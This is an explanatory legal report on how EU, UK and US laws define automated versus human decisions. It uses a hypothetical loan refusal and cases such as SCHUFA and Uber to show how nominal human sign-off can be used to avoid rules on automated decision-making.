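# How the law separates automated from human decisions, and how well the definitions hold up

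## Why does the law need a line between automated and human decisions?

Many legal rules apply only when a machine, and not a person, has made a decision. The European Union's privacy law restricts decisions about people "based solely on automated processing". Diplomats in Geneva are negotiating over lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), traffic laws distinguish self-driving cars from those that assist a driver, and financial regulators have special rules for algorithmic trading. Each of these needs a way to determine when a machine has made the decision, including in the ordinary case where a person also played a part. AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks, are making that case more common. Their designers have them ask users for approval as they work, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) observes that this blurs the line between user and overseer.

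Suppose a woman applies to a lender for a loan of 8,000 euros. The lender's software scores her application and returns "reject". The result appears on an employee's screen, he clicks a button marked "confirm", and the lender sends her a refusal.

One can describe this as a refusal by software that an employee passed on, or as a refusal by an employee who took advice from software. The applicant's rights may depend on which description applies, even though the facts are the same. If the software decided, the European privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), entitles her to information about the logic involved, and in most cases to have a person review the decision and to contest it. If the employee decided, she does not have those rights. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, think it likely that the vast majority of AI deployments are of this second kind.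 They go too far in suggesting that the GDPR gives people in these cases no protection at all, since its general principles cover any processing of personal data. But the rights she loses are the most useful ones for someone who has been refused.

Whether a decision counts as automated also matters a good deal to companies. In 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros, mainly because it found that Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts by fully automated means. Uber has appealed, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) quotes the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, as saying that a human should have reviewed the decisions first. Whether a human reviewed the invented lender's decisions depends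 on whether a click counts as a review.

Legislators have had two reasons for drawing the line. The older one is that a machine alone should not settle people's affairs. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) quotes the European Commission as saying in 1992 that "human judgment must have its place", and some lawyers nicknamed the resulting article the Kafka provision. The newer reason is about error and bias. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union explained that the extra rules address the particular risks of automated processing, including discrimination, and the need to keep mistakes to a minimum.

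The second reason is a weak basis for separating automated from human decisions. Software that marks down applicants from one part of town does so whether or not a person clicks to approve the result, and *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) makes the general point that many discrimination risks are similar for fully and partly automated decisions. The line is therefore at best a proxy for what worried legislators.

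### Trigger and duty

A statute can use a definition of "automated decision" in two ways. A trigger definition settles whether the law applies at all. In other cases the law applies anyway, and the definition helps to set a duty to keep a person in charge. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), Canada's rules for federal agencies impose such a duty by requiring a human to make the final decision when a system falls in either of the two highest impact levels. Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, also imposes one. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) interprets Article 14 as requiring that the person be able to override the system, not just be present.

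If the law makes human review a duty, an employee's careless one-second click is a breach, or at least poor compliance, but the law still plainly applies to the lender. If the absence of human review is instead the trigger for the law, the same click may exempt the lender from it altogether, including the requirements for notice, explanation and appeal and any others that depend on the definition.

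According to a National Law Review article on California's privacy rules for automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT), an organisation can use such tools and still "avoid the burdensome compliance activities" if there is enough human involvement. Wilson and colleagues find the same incentive in the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission withdrew in 2025. The draft did not cover systems in which a human played a role, which gave suppliers a reason to describe their products as having a "human in the loop" without being more specific.

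A lender can avoid the rules on automated decisions by involving a person, which isn't a problem in itself. If the lender hires someone who reads files and sometimes overrules the score, the applicant gets much of what the law was meant to give her. It becomes a problem when the lender can avoid the rules for far less money than it would take to help her.

Duties can also fail in practice. Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues from research on how people use algorithms that most people cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies then create false security and make vendors and policymakers less accountable. But the rest of the law still applies when a duty fails, whereas it does not when a trigger fails.

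Part of the difficulty is that the click is, in one sense, a human contribution. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) sort human roles by their causal position. A person is a "gate" if no decision can be issued without them, and a "switch" if the system runs by default and the person can step in to stop or change it. The lender's employee is a gate, and Baum and Laux say explicitly that a mandatory sign-off remains one however routine it becomes. If a second lender sent refusals automatically after an hour, an experienced credit officer who watched the queue and pulled the bad ones would be only a switch. A law based on causal position alone would classify the first lender's decisions as human and the second's as automated, though most applicants would rather deal with the second. Baum and Laux do not recommend such a law, and they treat the person's capacity, information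 and authority as a further question. However, they note that many readers take the word "solely" in the GDPR to require a gate.

### Five kinds of test

Legislators have tried several ways of defining when a machine has made a decision. This report groups them into five types for comparison, using its own labels rather than terms from any statute.

| Test | What it turns on | The lender's click |
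|---|---|---|
| Presence | Any human step takes the decision outside the rule | The employee clicked, so the rule does not apply |
| Quality | Human involvement counts only if the person understands the output, considers the case and can change the result | The rule applies unless he understood the score, considered her case and could have granted the loan |
| Influence | How much weight the machine's output carried, whoever signed | The rule applies if a low score nearly always ends in refusal |
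| Function | Which defined tasks the machine performs | The rule applies if scoring loan applicants is on the list of tasks |
| Capability | What the system is able to do without a person, however people use it on a given day | The rule applies if the software could send refusals with the "confirm" step turned off |

Real laws mix these tests. The United Kingdom's data protection rules on automated decisions now apply when there was "no meaningful human involvement", which is a quality test. Min's *The ADM moment* describes an Australian requirement that, from 10 December 2026, organisations disclose how they use programs that make, or "substantially contribute to", decisions with significant effects on people. The phrase "substantially contribute to" is an influence test. California starts with whether technology replaces human decisionmaking, then uses a quality test to define what a human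 has to do. The engineering levels for self-driving cars (SAE J3016) and the rules on algorithmic trading are based more on function, while some definitions of autonomous weapons are based more on capability.

A sixth option is to draw no line. A rule that every refused applicant must get reasons, or that no lender may discriminate by ethnic origin, applies whether a person or a machine made the decision. Having a person click to approve the machine's decision changes nothing under such a rule, so nobody has a motive to add that step. However, the rule also binds small lenders that use no software, and legislators will probably ask less of everyone than they would ask of machines alone. Some duties, such as reporting an error rate in technical documentation, also make little sense for a human credit officer.

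### Three ways around a definition

The most familiar route is nominal sign-off, where a person approves the machine's proposal but lacks the time, information, authority or practice to change it. The lender's employee has 300 refusals to confirm before lunch, sees the score but not the file, and has never known a colleague to overturn a refusal. Wagner, in *Liable, but Not in Control*, calls this "quasi-automation", with the human as a rubber stamp in an otherwise completely automated system. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls it "fictional human oversight" and adds that it can arise without anyone planning it. Pressure from the organisation can gradually reduce review to confirmation. Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, also contributes to this.

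Strict wording in a statute does not guarantee real human involvement. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) reports criticism that the British law creates incentives for token involvement, even though its text includes the word "meaningful". Much depends on how that word is interpreted, and ministers have the power to define it.

Another route is to split the decision so that no single part looks like a decision. The case before the Court of Justice, which also concerned a loan, was of this kind. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had supplied negative information about a woman to a third party, which then refused to lend to her. When she asked how her score was calculated, SCHUFA outlined its methods but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets, and said that its business partners made the actual decisions. A lender in that position generally does not know how the agency arrived at the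 score, so the agency and the lender could each refer the applicant to the other. The Court saw "a risk of circumventing" the law in this and held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

That answer rests on a finding by the German court that a poor score led banks to refuse loans in almost all cases. The privacy association IAPP's *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision making rulings* calls the premise questionable, because credit agencies typically tell lenders in their contracts not to decide on the score alone. That may be so, but an influence test depends on how lenders use the score in practice, which can differ from what their contracts say.

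A single firm can also split a decision into steps, some automated and some human. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* gives the example of content moderators at social networks, who judge only the posts that software has picked out for them. The invented lender could have its employee carefully weigh every application above a certain score, while those below it lapse as "not progressed". Every decision the employee makes would then be a human one, but he would never see the applicants with low scores.

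The easiest way to avoid rules on automated decisions is to relabel the product. Without changing how its office works, the lender can stop calling its product a decision engine and call it a decision-support system, meaning one that recommends, scores or ranks while a person formally decides. The label is useful because much software does supplement human judgment, and *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) concludes that such systems appear to escape the GDPR's prohibition. Some drafters have anticipated this. California's rules exempt a list of everyday tools, but only where those tools do not replace human decisionmaking. In its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*, the California Privacy Protection Agency explains that businesses cannot avoid the rules by setting up a listed tool to make significant decisions without human involvement.

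### Spreadsheets and calculators

Legislators could close all three routes by covering anything that helps a person decide, but the law would then apply to nearly every office in the world. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) calls a definition over-inclusive if it covers cases that do not need regulating given the law's aim. It traces the objection to the principle of proportionality, under which a law should not go further than its purpose requires.

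California's draft regulations covered technology that "substantially facilitate[s]" human decisionmaking. Several commenters feared that this definition could reach spreadsheets, calculators, databases and nearly all common business software, according to Bloomberg Government's *California's ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape*. The California Privacy Protection Agency changed "facilitate" to "replace", saying that it wanted to focus for now on the riskier uses, those without human involvement, and to make the rules simpler for businesses to apply.

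A spreadsheet can do the same work as the lender's scoring software. An earlier draft, according to another National Law Review article, gave the example of a spreadsheet that runs an analysis to decide who gets promoted. The commenters had a point about breadth, but a list of harmless products would not have addressed their concern, because the harm depends on how a product is used.

### What would count as holding up

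The best evidence that a definition works is a case in which somebody relied on a human sign-off and a court or regulator refused to accept it. Cases in which the sign-off kept a company outside the law are evidence against the definition, but they are harder to find because such a company files no reports under that law and pays no fines under it. A record with few cases may therefore mean that everyone complies or that everyone has avoided the law. Even a very large fine can be weak evidence that a definition works. The Dutch authority's finding that Uber's decisions were fully automated shows that the European definition covers a firm without an effective human step, but it gives little indication of whether the definition would cover a firm that has added a plausible one.

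It also matters how easy the test is to check. Schuett asks that officials be able to tell "with little effort", from information they typically have, whether a case falls under a definition. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) likewise recommends that each element of a legal definition match something people can observe or document. A presence test is easy to check, since the lender's log records a click at 10:42. But it is also the easiest test to satisfy with an empty gesture, because evidence that an inspector can check quickly is usually easy for a company to produce.

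A quality test is difficult to fake, but it is also much harder to check. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) calls it "almost impossible" to prove from outside that a human actually made a decision. That may be too pessimistic where a regulator can demand records. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* proposes testing whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and organisational protection to judge for themselves, and records can show some of this. At the lender, an inspector could look at how long each file stayed open, what the screen showed, and how often anyone overturned a score. The applicant can see none of this, while the lender holds nearly all the evidence and chooses what to log.

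## When is a decision "based solely on automated processing" in Europe?

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to certain decisions made by machine. It applies if there is a decision about a person, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects for that person or affects them in a similarly significant way. The invented lender's refusal easily meets the last condition, since the GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Whether Article 22 protects the applicant therefore depends on the meaning of "solely" and, as it turned out, of "decision".

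The condition about effects is meant to exclude trivial automation. A change to someone's contractual position is a legal effect, and IAPP's *WP29 releases guidelines on profiling under the GDPR* adds interference with voting or with taking legal action. Other effects count only if they are important enough to deserve attention, as losing a job would be. A badly chosen advertisement usually does not meet that standard.

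A company may still fully automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A law that authorises the automation must include its own safeguards. Tighter limits apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as health data.

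Article 22 covers decisions made without human involvement, and part of the remedy it provides is human intervention. If the employee's click on "confirm" counted as human involvement, the applicant would lose her right to have a person look at her case, because the employee would be treated as having already done so.

Lawyers used to disagree about whether Article 22 is a ban or only a right to object. Regulators read it as a ban with exceptions, according to Bird & Bird's *Article 29 Working Party Guidelines on Automated Decision-Making and Profiling*, and the Court of Justice agreed in 2023. A lender that automates its refusals without a valid exception therefore breaks the law even if no applicant complains.

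### How "solely" acquired a second meaning

The idea of restricting decisions based solely on automated processing is older than the GDPR. A French data protection law of January 1978 barred courts from basing any assessment of a person's conduct on an automated profile of their personality. Public authorities and private firms could use such a profile, but not as the sole basis for a decision.

The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 adopted the milder version for everyone. It covered decisions based solely on processing meant to evaluate things like creditworthiness, conduct or performance at work. Taken literally, this is a presence test, because a decision to which a person contributed anything is not solely automated. Germany's Federal Court of Justice came close to that reading in 2014, when a woman sued the credit agency SCHUFA over its scores. The court held that a score is not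 an automated decision if it only provides a basis for a decision that a person has yet to make. But German law was not entirely literal by then, because its statute treated a decision as automated if no natural person had assessed its substance.

European regulators took a similar view shortly before the GDPR took effect, in the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), which lawyers usually call WP251. The Working Party was the body in which the national data protection authorities then met. The campaign group Privacy International (2017) welcomed a sentence in the draft: "the controller cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement". The controller is the organisation responsible for the data, here the lender. IAPP's example of such involvement is employees who rubber-stamp automatically generated profiles.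 Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling* explains that oversight must be more than a "token gesture" to count. It must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, and that person should assess all the relevant data.

The regulators' guidelines changed the test from whether a human was involved to whether that involvement was meaningful, without any change to the statute. They had a good reason, since the ban would protect nobody if any click by a human could lift it. But the guidelines do not bind courts, and a judge who preferred the literal meaning of "solely" could have ignored them. The new reading is now so familiar that *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) defines its subject as decisions "without meaningful human involvement", a phrase that does not appear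 in Article 22.

The draft guidelines also gave two examples about loans. In the first, a human decides whether to grant the loan based on a machine-produced profile. In the second, an algorithm decides and the applicant receives the result automatically, without meaningful human input. Only the second falls under Article 22. Privacy International asked the regulators to strengthen their guidance on this distinction, and the invented lender shows why they needed to. Its employee formally decides based on a profile, as in the first example, but contributes as little as the humans in the second.

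In 2024, Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, published criteria for judging a reviewer. Roughly, the reviewer needs the authority to depart from the machine's result, the knowledge to assess it, and enough time and information from the organisation to do so. The reviewer also has to be diligent, because a qualified person who never opens the file adds nothing. The lender's employee, who has 300 refusals to confirm before lunch and sees only a score on his screen, would fail most of these criteria. A conscientious colleague with ten files a day might pass, although experiments suggest that competent reviewers often defer to machines too.

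### SCHUFA: the score as the decision

WP251 assumes that a single organisation adds a person to its own process. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (C-634/21, the SCHUFA case), the machine belonged to SCHUFA, the agency that scored the woman, and the person worked for the lender that refused her. She asked SCHUFA to explain her score and to erase data that she thought was wrong. Dissatisfied with its reply, she complained to the data protection commissioner of the German state of Hesse, who declined to act. She then sued, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score was itself a decision under Article 22.

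SCHUFA argued that only its customers made decisions. If so, Article 22 could apply only to the lender, and only if nobody there had been meaningfully involved in the decision.

In December 2023 the Court applied the conditions of Article 22 to the score instead of to the loan. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the Court gave the word a broad meaning that includes calculating a probability that someone will pay. The Court found that the score was based "solely" on automated processing, since SCHUFA's software produces it. It held that a score significantly affects a person if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with that person. The Wiesbaden court's finding that refusal nearly always followed an insufficient score was enough to meet this test.

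Once the score counts as the decision, the bank employee can't make it any less automated, because he only comes in afterwards. How independently he judges matters only as evidence of how much the score affects the applicant. The Court thus read the provision as a test of how much influence the score has, although it appears to test whether a human was involved. The Court didn't have to decide whether the bank's review was any good.

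The Court wanted to close a gap in applicants' access to information. If the score were only a preparatory step, SCHUFA would not owe the applicant the explanation that the GDPR requires for automated decisions, and the lender generally could not supply it. The arrangement also resembled the first WP251 loan example, in which a human decides on the basis of an automated profile. After the judgment, whoever produces the profile can no longer safely rely on that example to avoid the rules on automated decisions.

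SCHUFA now needed one of the exceptions for its scores. The contract exception was an awkward fit because the agency usually has no contract with the loan applicant. A section on scoring in German data protection law might have served as authorisation by statute, but the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that the section was compatible with EU law. The Court of Justice left that question to the Wiesbaden court.

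### How strong is "strongly"?

The Court set no threshold, so it is unclear whether its ruling covers a lender that refuses seven in ten applicants with low scores, or one that combines the score with income and savings in its own formula. It is also unclear whether a court should consider all applicants or only those with low scores. If a bank rejected nearly everyone below a cut-off and carefully examined everyone above it, the score would seem moderately important across all applicants but would be decisive for those below the cut-off. The Wiesbaden court's finding was about insufficient scores, which suggests that courts should look at the applicants with low scores.

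Critics think the judgment is too broad. The same score can count as a decision at one bank but only as information at another, so the agency's legal position depends on how its customers use the score, which it may not know. The safeguards also fit badly, because a SCHUFA employee can correct a score but cannot grant the loan. The court's reasoning could also extend beyond credit to firms that sell fraud scores, screen tenants or rank job applicants.

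Suppose a careful credit officer reads every file and agrees with a very accurate score 97 times in 100. Her decisions are human under WP251, but the score may still count as an automated decision under the SCHUFA test, because the outcomes look the same as in an office where everybody clicks "confirm". Outcome statistics cannot show whether a reviewer follows the score or independently reaches the same result.

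These objections show that the test is imprecise and will sometimes apply to firms that were not trying to evade the law, but none of them includes a better way to protect the applicant. Without the judgment, a lender could cheaply avoid much of Article 22 by buying its scores from an agency, which would profit from the arrangement. Agencies can ask customers how they use the scores and can put conditions in their contracts, which answers the complaint that they cannot know.

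### Human steps that companies have relied on

Uber drivers brought the clearest case about a claimed human review. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud. It maintained that its software only flagged suspicious patterns, and that specialists in a risk team investigated before anyone lost an account. In March 2021 the Amsterdam district court accepted this and ruled that the deactivations were not solely automated. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion, because Uber had not shown that its staff's role was much more than symbolic. Uber had not adequately explained these employees' qualifications and knowledge, or shown that they had talked to the drivers before acting.

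Ola, a competitor of Uber, used a system that deducted money from drivers' earnings for rides it classed as invalid, and the Amsterdam judges found no human involvement in those deductions. The two courts also disagreed about whether Uber's automatic allocation of rides affected drivers significantly enough for Article 22. The district court thought it did not, and the appeal court thought it did. The appeal court's view seems more realistic for a driver whose income comes from the rides an app assigns.

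Austria's public employment service, the AMS, had developed software that estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work and sorted them into three groups, which affected the support they could get. The data protection authority prohibited the system in August 2020. The AMS argued that its counsellors could change the classification, had the final say, and had instructions on how to handle the software's result. The Federal Administrative Court accepted this argument and lifted the ban that December. Three years later, shortly after the SCHUFA judgment, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court set that ruling aside and sent the case back for findings on how strongly the software's result determined what the counsellors did.

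In both disputes, a court first accepted the company's defence based on a description of what staff were supposed to do, but a higher court rejected it after asking what happened in practice. Drivers cannot see what happens inside Uber's risk team, so the appeal court expected Uber to explain it. Under this approach, a company that claims a human review but keeps no record of one is in a weak position. This is much better for applicants and drivers than requiring them to prove that the review was empty.

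Credit cases since 2023 have been less about reviewers, because the human step that agencies point to is a decision by someone else. The Austrian agency KSV1870 faced a complaint after an energy supplier rejected a customer because of the agency's score. Similarly to SCHUFA, KSV1870 argued that the supplier had made the decision, and the argument failed for much the same reason.

In 2025 Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company 492,000 euros after its systems had refused, without human involvement, credit card applications from several customers with good credit ratings. The customers had asked for reasons and received inadequate answers. Berlin's authority had fined a bank 300,000 euros in 2023 over a similar refusal. Both fines were for failing to explain the decision, not for automating it. A company that admits its decisions are automated and explains them properly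 faces much less risk, at least if one of the exceptions covers it.

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided by the Court of Justice in February 2025, concerned how much a company must explain about an automated decision. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing about ten euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. Nobody relied on a human reviewer. The Court held that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, since few people could understand it, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be.

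The company had invoked trade secrets, as SCHUFA had before it. The Court did not reject such claims altogether, but a company making one has to submit the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. Without this ruling, people could have established that a SCHUFA score was an automated decision and still have received only generalities about it.

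SCHUFA responded to the 2023 judgment by asking its business customers how they used its scores, and reported that for most of them the score was important but not decisive. That answer is convenient for both SCHUFA and its customers, and it is hard to reconcile with what the Wiesbaden court had found. In 2026 the agency went further and introduced a new score, which runs from 100 to 999 points and depends on twelve published criteria. Consumers can see how many points they get for each criterion. This makes it easier to find a mistake or understand a refusal, and it is close to the kind of explanation that the Court described in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. However, the score is still just as automated, and the change does not reduce the banks' dependence on it.

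### The British version

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with four new articles, 22A to 22D. They took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The British "no meaningful human involvement" test comes from Article 22A. It puts into statute what European regulators had achieved through guidelines, so a British company cannot argue that a decision is not "solely" automated just because a human contributed something. Whoever assesses the involvement must also consider how far the decision came about through profiling, which adds a little of the influence test to what is otherwise a quality test.

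The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), added some detail in its draft guidance of 31 March 2026, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*. The law firm Wiggin reports that the draft gives "decision" a broad meaning, roughly any conclusion or outcome that a system reaches. A credit score might therefore count as a decision in Britain too, although the SCHUFA judgment does not bind British courts. But the statute refers to human involvement "in the taking of the decision", and a credit agency could argue that the lender takes the decision.

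The ICO's position on reviewers is close to that of WP251, with more emphasis on timing. According to an article on recruitment published by Chambers and Partners, an employer must make sure that a person can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority to change it. A manager who reviews rejected candidates a week after they were sent rejection emails does not meet this standard, however carefully she does it, though her review may still be useful as a remedy for those who complain.

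Employers seem to be some way from meeting this standard. The ICO spoke to more than 30 of them about automated recruitment, and according to the law firm A&O Shearman, one of its main findings was that employers often relied on the tools alone, without effective human oversight. A draft impact assessment by the ICO (2026) also mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The sample of employers was small and nothing suggests it was random, but they were willing to talk to their regulator, so they were probably not the worst.

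The greater change is to the rules for decisions that do count as automated. The ICO, quoted on the legal blog Inside Privacy, says the reform moves "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". A British lender may now refuse loans by machine without first finding an exception, though strict limits remain if it uses sensitive data. It must inform the applicant, let her respond and contest the decision, and provide human intervention if she asks for it.

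This weakens the motive for nominal sign-off. A lender in the EU that admits to automated refusals may find that it had no right to make them, so it has good reason to have an employee click "confirm" on each one. A British lender that admits the same thing mostly takes on the cost of notices and appeals. Some will still prefer to avoid that cost, but they have less to gain from pretending that a person decided. However, applicants lose the protection of the ban, and many people who receive an automated refusal will never use a right to challenge it.

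### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The European Commission proposed moving the EU partway in the same direction. Its Digital Omnibus of 19 November 2025, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws, would reword Article 22 to say that automated decisions are allowed under certain conditions, rather than that people have a right not to be subject to them. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, objects that the Commission wants to abandon a general ban and make automated decisions easier. The digital rights organisation EDRi (2026) makes a similar criticism.

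The practical effect would come mainly from the contract exception. Regulators have always wanted companies to interpret "necessary" narrowly. A person could nearly always decide on a loan application, so it is hard to claim that the contract makes an automated decision necessary. The Commission's text would allow automation under this exception even if a person could make the decision. The invented lender could then openly automate its refusals, provided that it explained them and offered human intervention afterwards.

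The member states' governments, which negotiate in the Council, have changed position on this. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) noted with approval that an early compromise seemed to drop the change to the structure of Article 22. A later draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) of 21 May, does amend the article but keeps the traditional wording of a "right not to be subject" to automated decisions. Its preamble retains the Commission's main point, that a company can rely on the contract exception even if a human could make the decision. It adds that a company with several equally effective automated methods should choose the least intrusive one. Under that draft, the article would still look like a ban, but with a considerably wider exception.

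Neither the Commission's proposal nor the May draft defines "solely" or writes the WP251 standard into the law. Regulators and courts would still decide whether a click counts as human involvement, but the question would matter less often because lenders and others who deal with people under contract would have a lawful way to automate. Little would change for decisions outside contracts, such as those of the Austrian job centre.

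The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but Parliament still has to agree its own. Rijo (2026) counts more than 1,000 amendments in Parliament in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. In June, a joint draft report by two parliamentary committees largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier committee draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Parliament should have a position in February, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), and negotiations with the Council can start only then. Until those negotiations finish, the existing Article 22 applies.

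## How do California, New York City and Colorado define an automated decision?

The United States has no general privacy law like the GDPR, so states and cities have written their own definitions of an automated decision. California, New York City and Colorado differ considerably on how much a person must contribute to a decision before the rules stop applying. California's record is the most informative because its privacy agency published successive drafts and answered objections.

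### California: from "facilitate" to "replace"

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) requires the California Privacy Protection Agency to write rules on automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT), but leaves the agency to define the term. The agency's definition went through three main versions.

| Version | What the technology has to do | What adding a human reviewer achieves |
|---|---|---|
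| 2023 draft | Make a decision, or facilitate a person's decision, in whole or in part | Nothing |
| November 2024 draft | Execute a decision, replace human decisionmaking or "substantially facilitate" it, meaning that the output is a key factor | Nothing, unless the output then matters less |
| Final text | "Replace" or "substantially replace" human decisionmaking | Takes the decision outside the rules, if the reviewer meets three conditions |

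California's 2023 wording would have covered almost any software that helps someone decide. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024) added the word "substantially", so the definition covered only software with enough influence on the decision. Under the final text, quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), a business substantially replaces human decisionmaking when it uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement.

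*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) sets out the three conditions for human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. These conditions are close to the standard that European regulators developed for Article 22, and the law firm Manatt also sees the change as a move towards the GDPR.

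The 2024 draft would probably have covered decisions by both an employee who clicks "confirm" on every refusal and a careful credit officer who nearly always agrees with the score. The final text covers only the employee's decisions. As written, then, the agency's change excludes only decisions with a real reviewer, where applicants need the rules least.

In practice it gave up more than that. Under the 2024 draft, adding a human reviewer didn't help a lender unless the score then counted for less in the decision, but the final text lets any lender that can describe a competent reviewer argue that it owes the applicant no notice and no appeal.

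### The objections and the agency's replies

The California Privacy Protection Agency proposed the "substantially facilitate" text on 22 November 2024 and extended the comment period to February because of the Los Angeles wildfires, according to its background statement (2025). It published the narrower text on 9 May 2025 and took comments until 2 June. The agency summarises and answers those comments in *FSOR Appendix B*.

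Several commenters thought even the narrower definition was too broad because it would cover hiring platforms, inventory systems and software that calculates routine bonuses. They said voters had not intended this when they approved Proposition 24, the 2020 ballot measure that created the agency. The agency replied that its ADMT requirements apply only when a business uses the technology to make a significant decision without human involvement. That seems to answer the concern about inventory systems. Hiring platforms may still be covered, but regulating hiring decisions is one of the rules' purposes.

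Another commenter argued that the agency had authority to regulate only fully automated systems, so even "substantially replace" went too far. The agency pointed out that the CCPA refers to "automated decisionmaking technology, including profiling" and does not limit this to "solely" automated decisions. It said both the earlier and the revised definitions were within its authority. If that is right, the law did not force the agency to narrow the definition. CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, had also objected that the 2024 draft conflicted with existing statutory rights and exemptions.

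Some businesses proposed looser conditions for the reviewer. The reviewer would look at "necessary" instead of "relevant" information, and would only have to be equipped to analyse outputs when appropriate, with no duty to look at each result. These changes would have mattered more than the arguments about spreadsheets, because a lender could have met the conditions with one well-trained employee who had full authority but never opened a file. The agency refused, though it conceded that a reviewer need not analyse "all" information.

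Critics on the other side thought the agency had made the rules too easy to avoid. They said the new text exempted any technology where a person had "even glancing involvement", and that businesses had used the same strategy to get around New York City's hiring law. They cited automation bias and asked the agency to require that reviewers have enough time and resources.

The agency answered that analysing the output already "includes devoting the necessary time and resources". This reading is helpful because nobody can properly analyse 300 scores in a morning. But the agency gave it in a reply to a comment, not in the regulation, so a court could give it less weight.

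It also said that a business "cannot self-certify out of coverage", because a business that did so wrongly would be violating the CCPA. That is legally correct but doesn't answer the objection, because the business still makes the first judgment about whether its reviewer is good enough. If it wrongly decides that the reviewer is, it sends no notices, and the people affected have little reason to suspect that it owed them one.

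One commenter worried that the definition could cover AI agents that automate routine business functions. The agency declined to exempt them and said the requirements apply to the extent that a business uses these agents as ADMT to make a significant decision.

The ADMT duties apply from 1 January 2027, so there has been nothing to enforce yet. They require a business that uses ADMT for a significant decision to tell people beforehand, give them access to information about how it used the technology, and usually offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the result. Smaller firms are exempt because, as Zweifel-Keegan explains, the CCPA binds only businesses that have revenue above roughly 28 million dollars, handle the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing personal data.

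### New York City: how much the score weighs

New York City's law is narrower and has been in force longer. The New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) defines an automated employment decision tool as one that issues a simplified output, such as a score or recommendation, and that an employer uses to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". An employer may use such a tool for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias by sex, race and ethnicity within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The city began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

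Nearly everything depends on the words "substantially assist", because when the law came into force no vendor seemed to be selling a hiring tool that dispensed with human discretion altogether. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) gives the whole phrase three possible meanings. An employer substantially assists or replaces its discretion if it

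- relies solely on the tool's output, with no other factors considered,
- gives the output more weight than any other single criterion, or
- uses the output to overrule conclusions it reached from other factors, including human decisions.

This is an influence test, so the law applies even when a thoughtful recruiter has full authority over the decision, if the score still weighs more than anything else. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), says that the law applies when a tool substantially helps to assess candidates at any point in the process, so early screening counts. The guidance also says that the law covers only people who have applied, which leaves out an employer that uses software to search a bank of CVs and invite applications.

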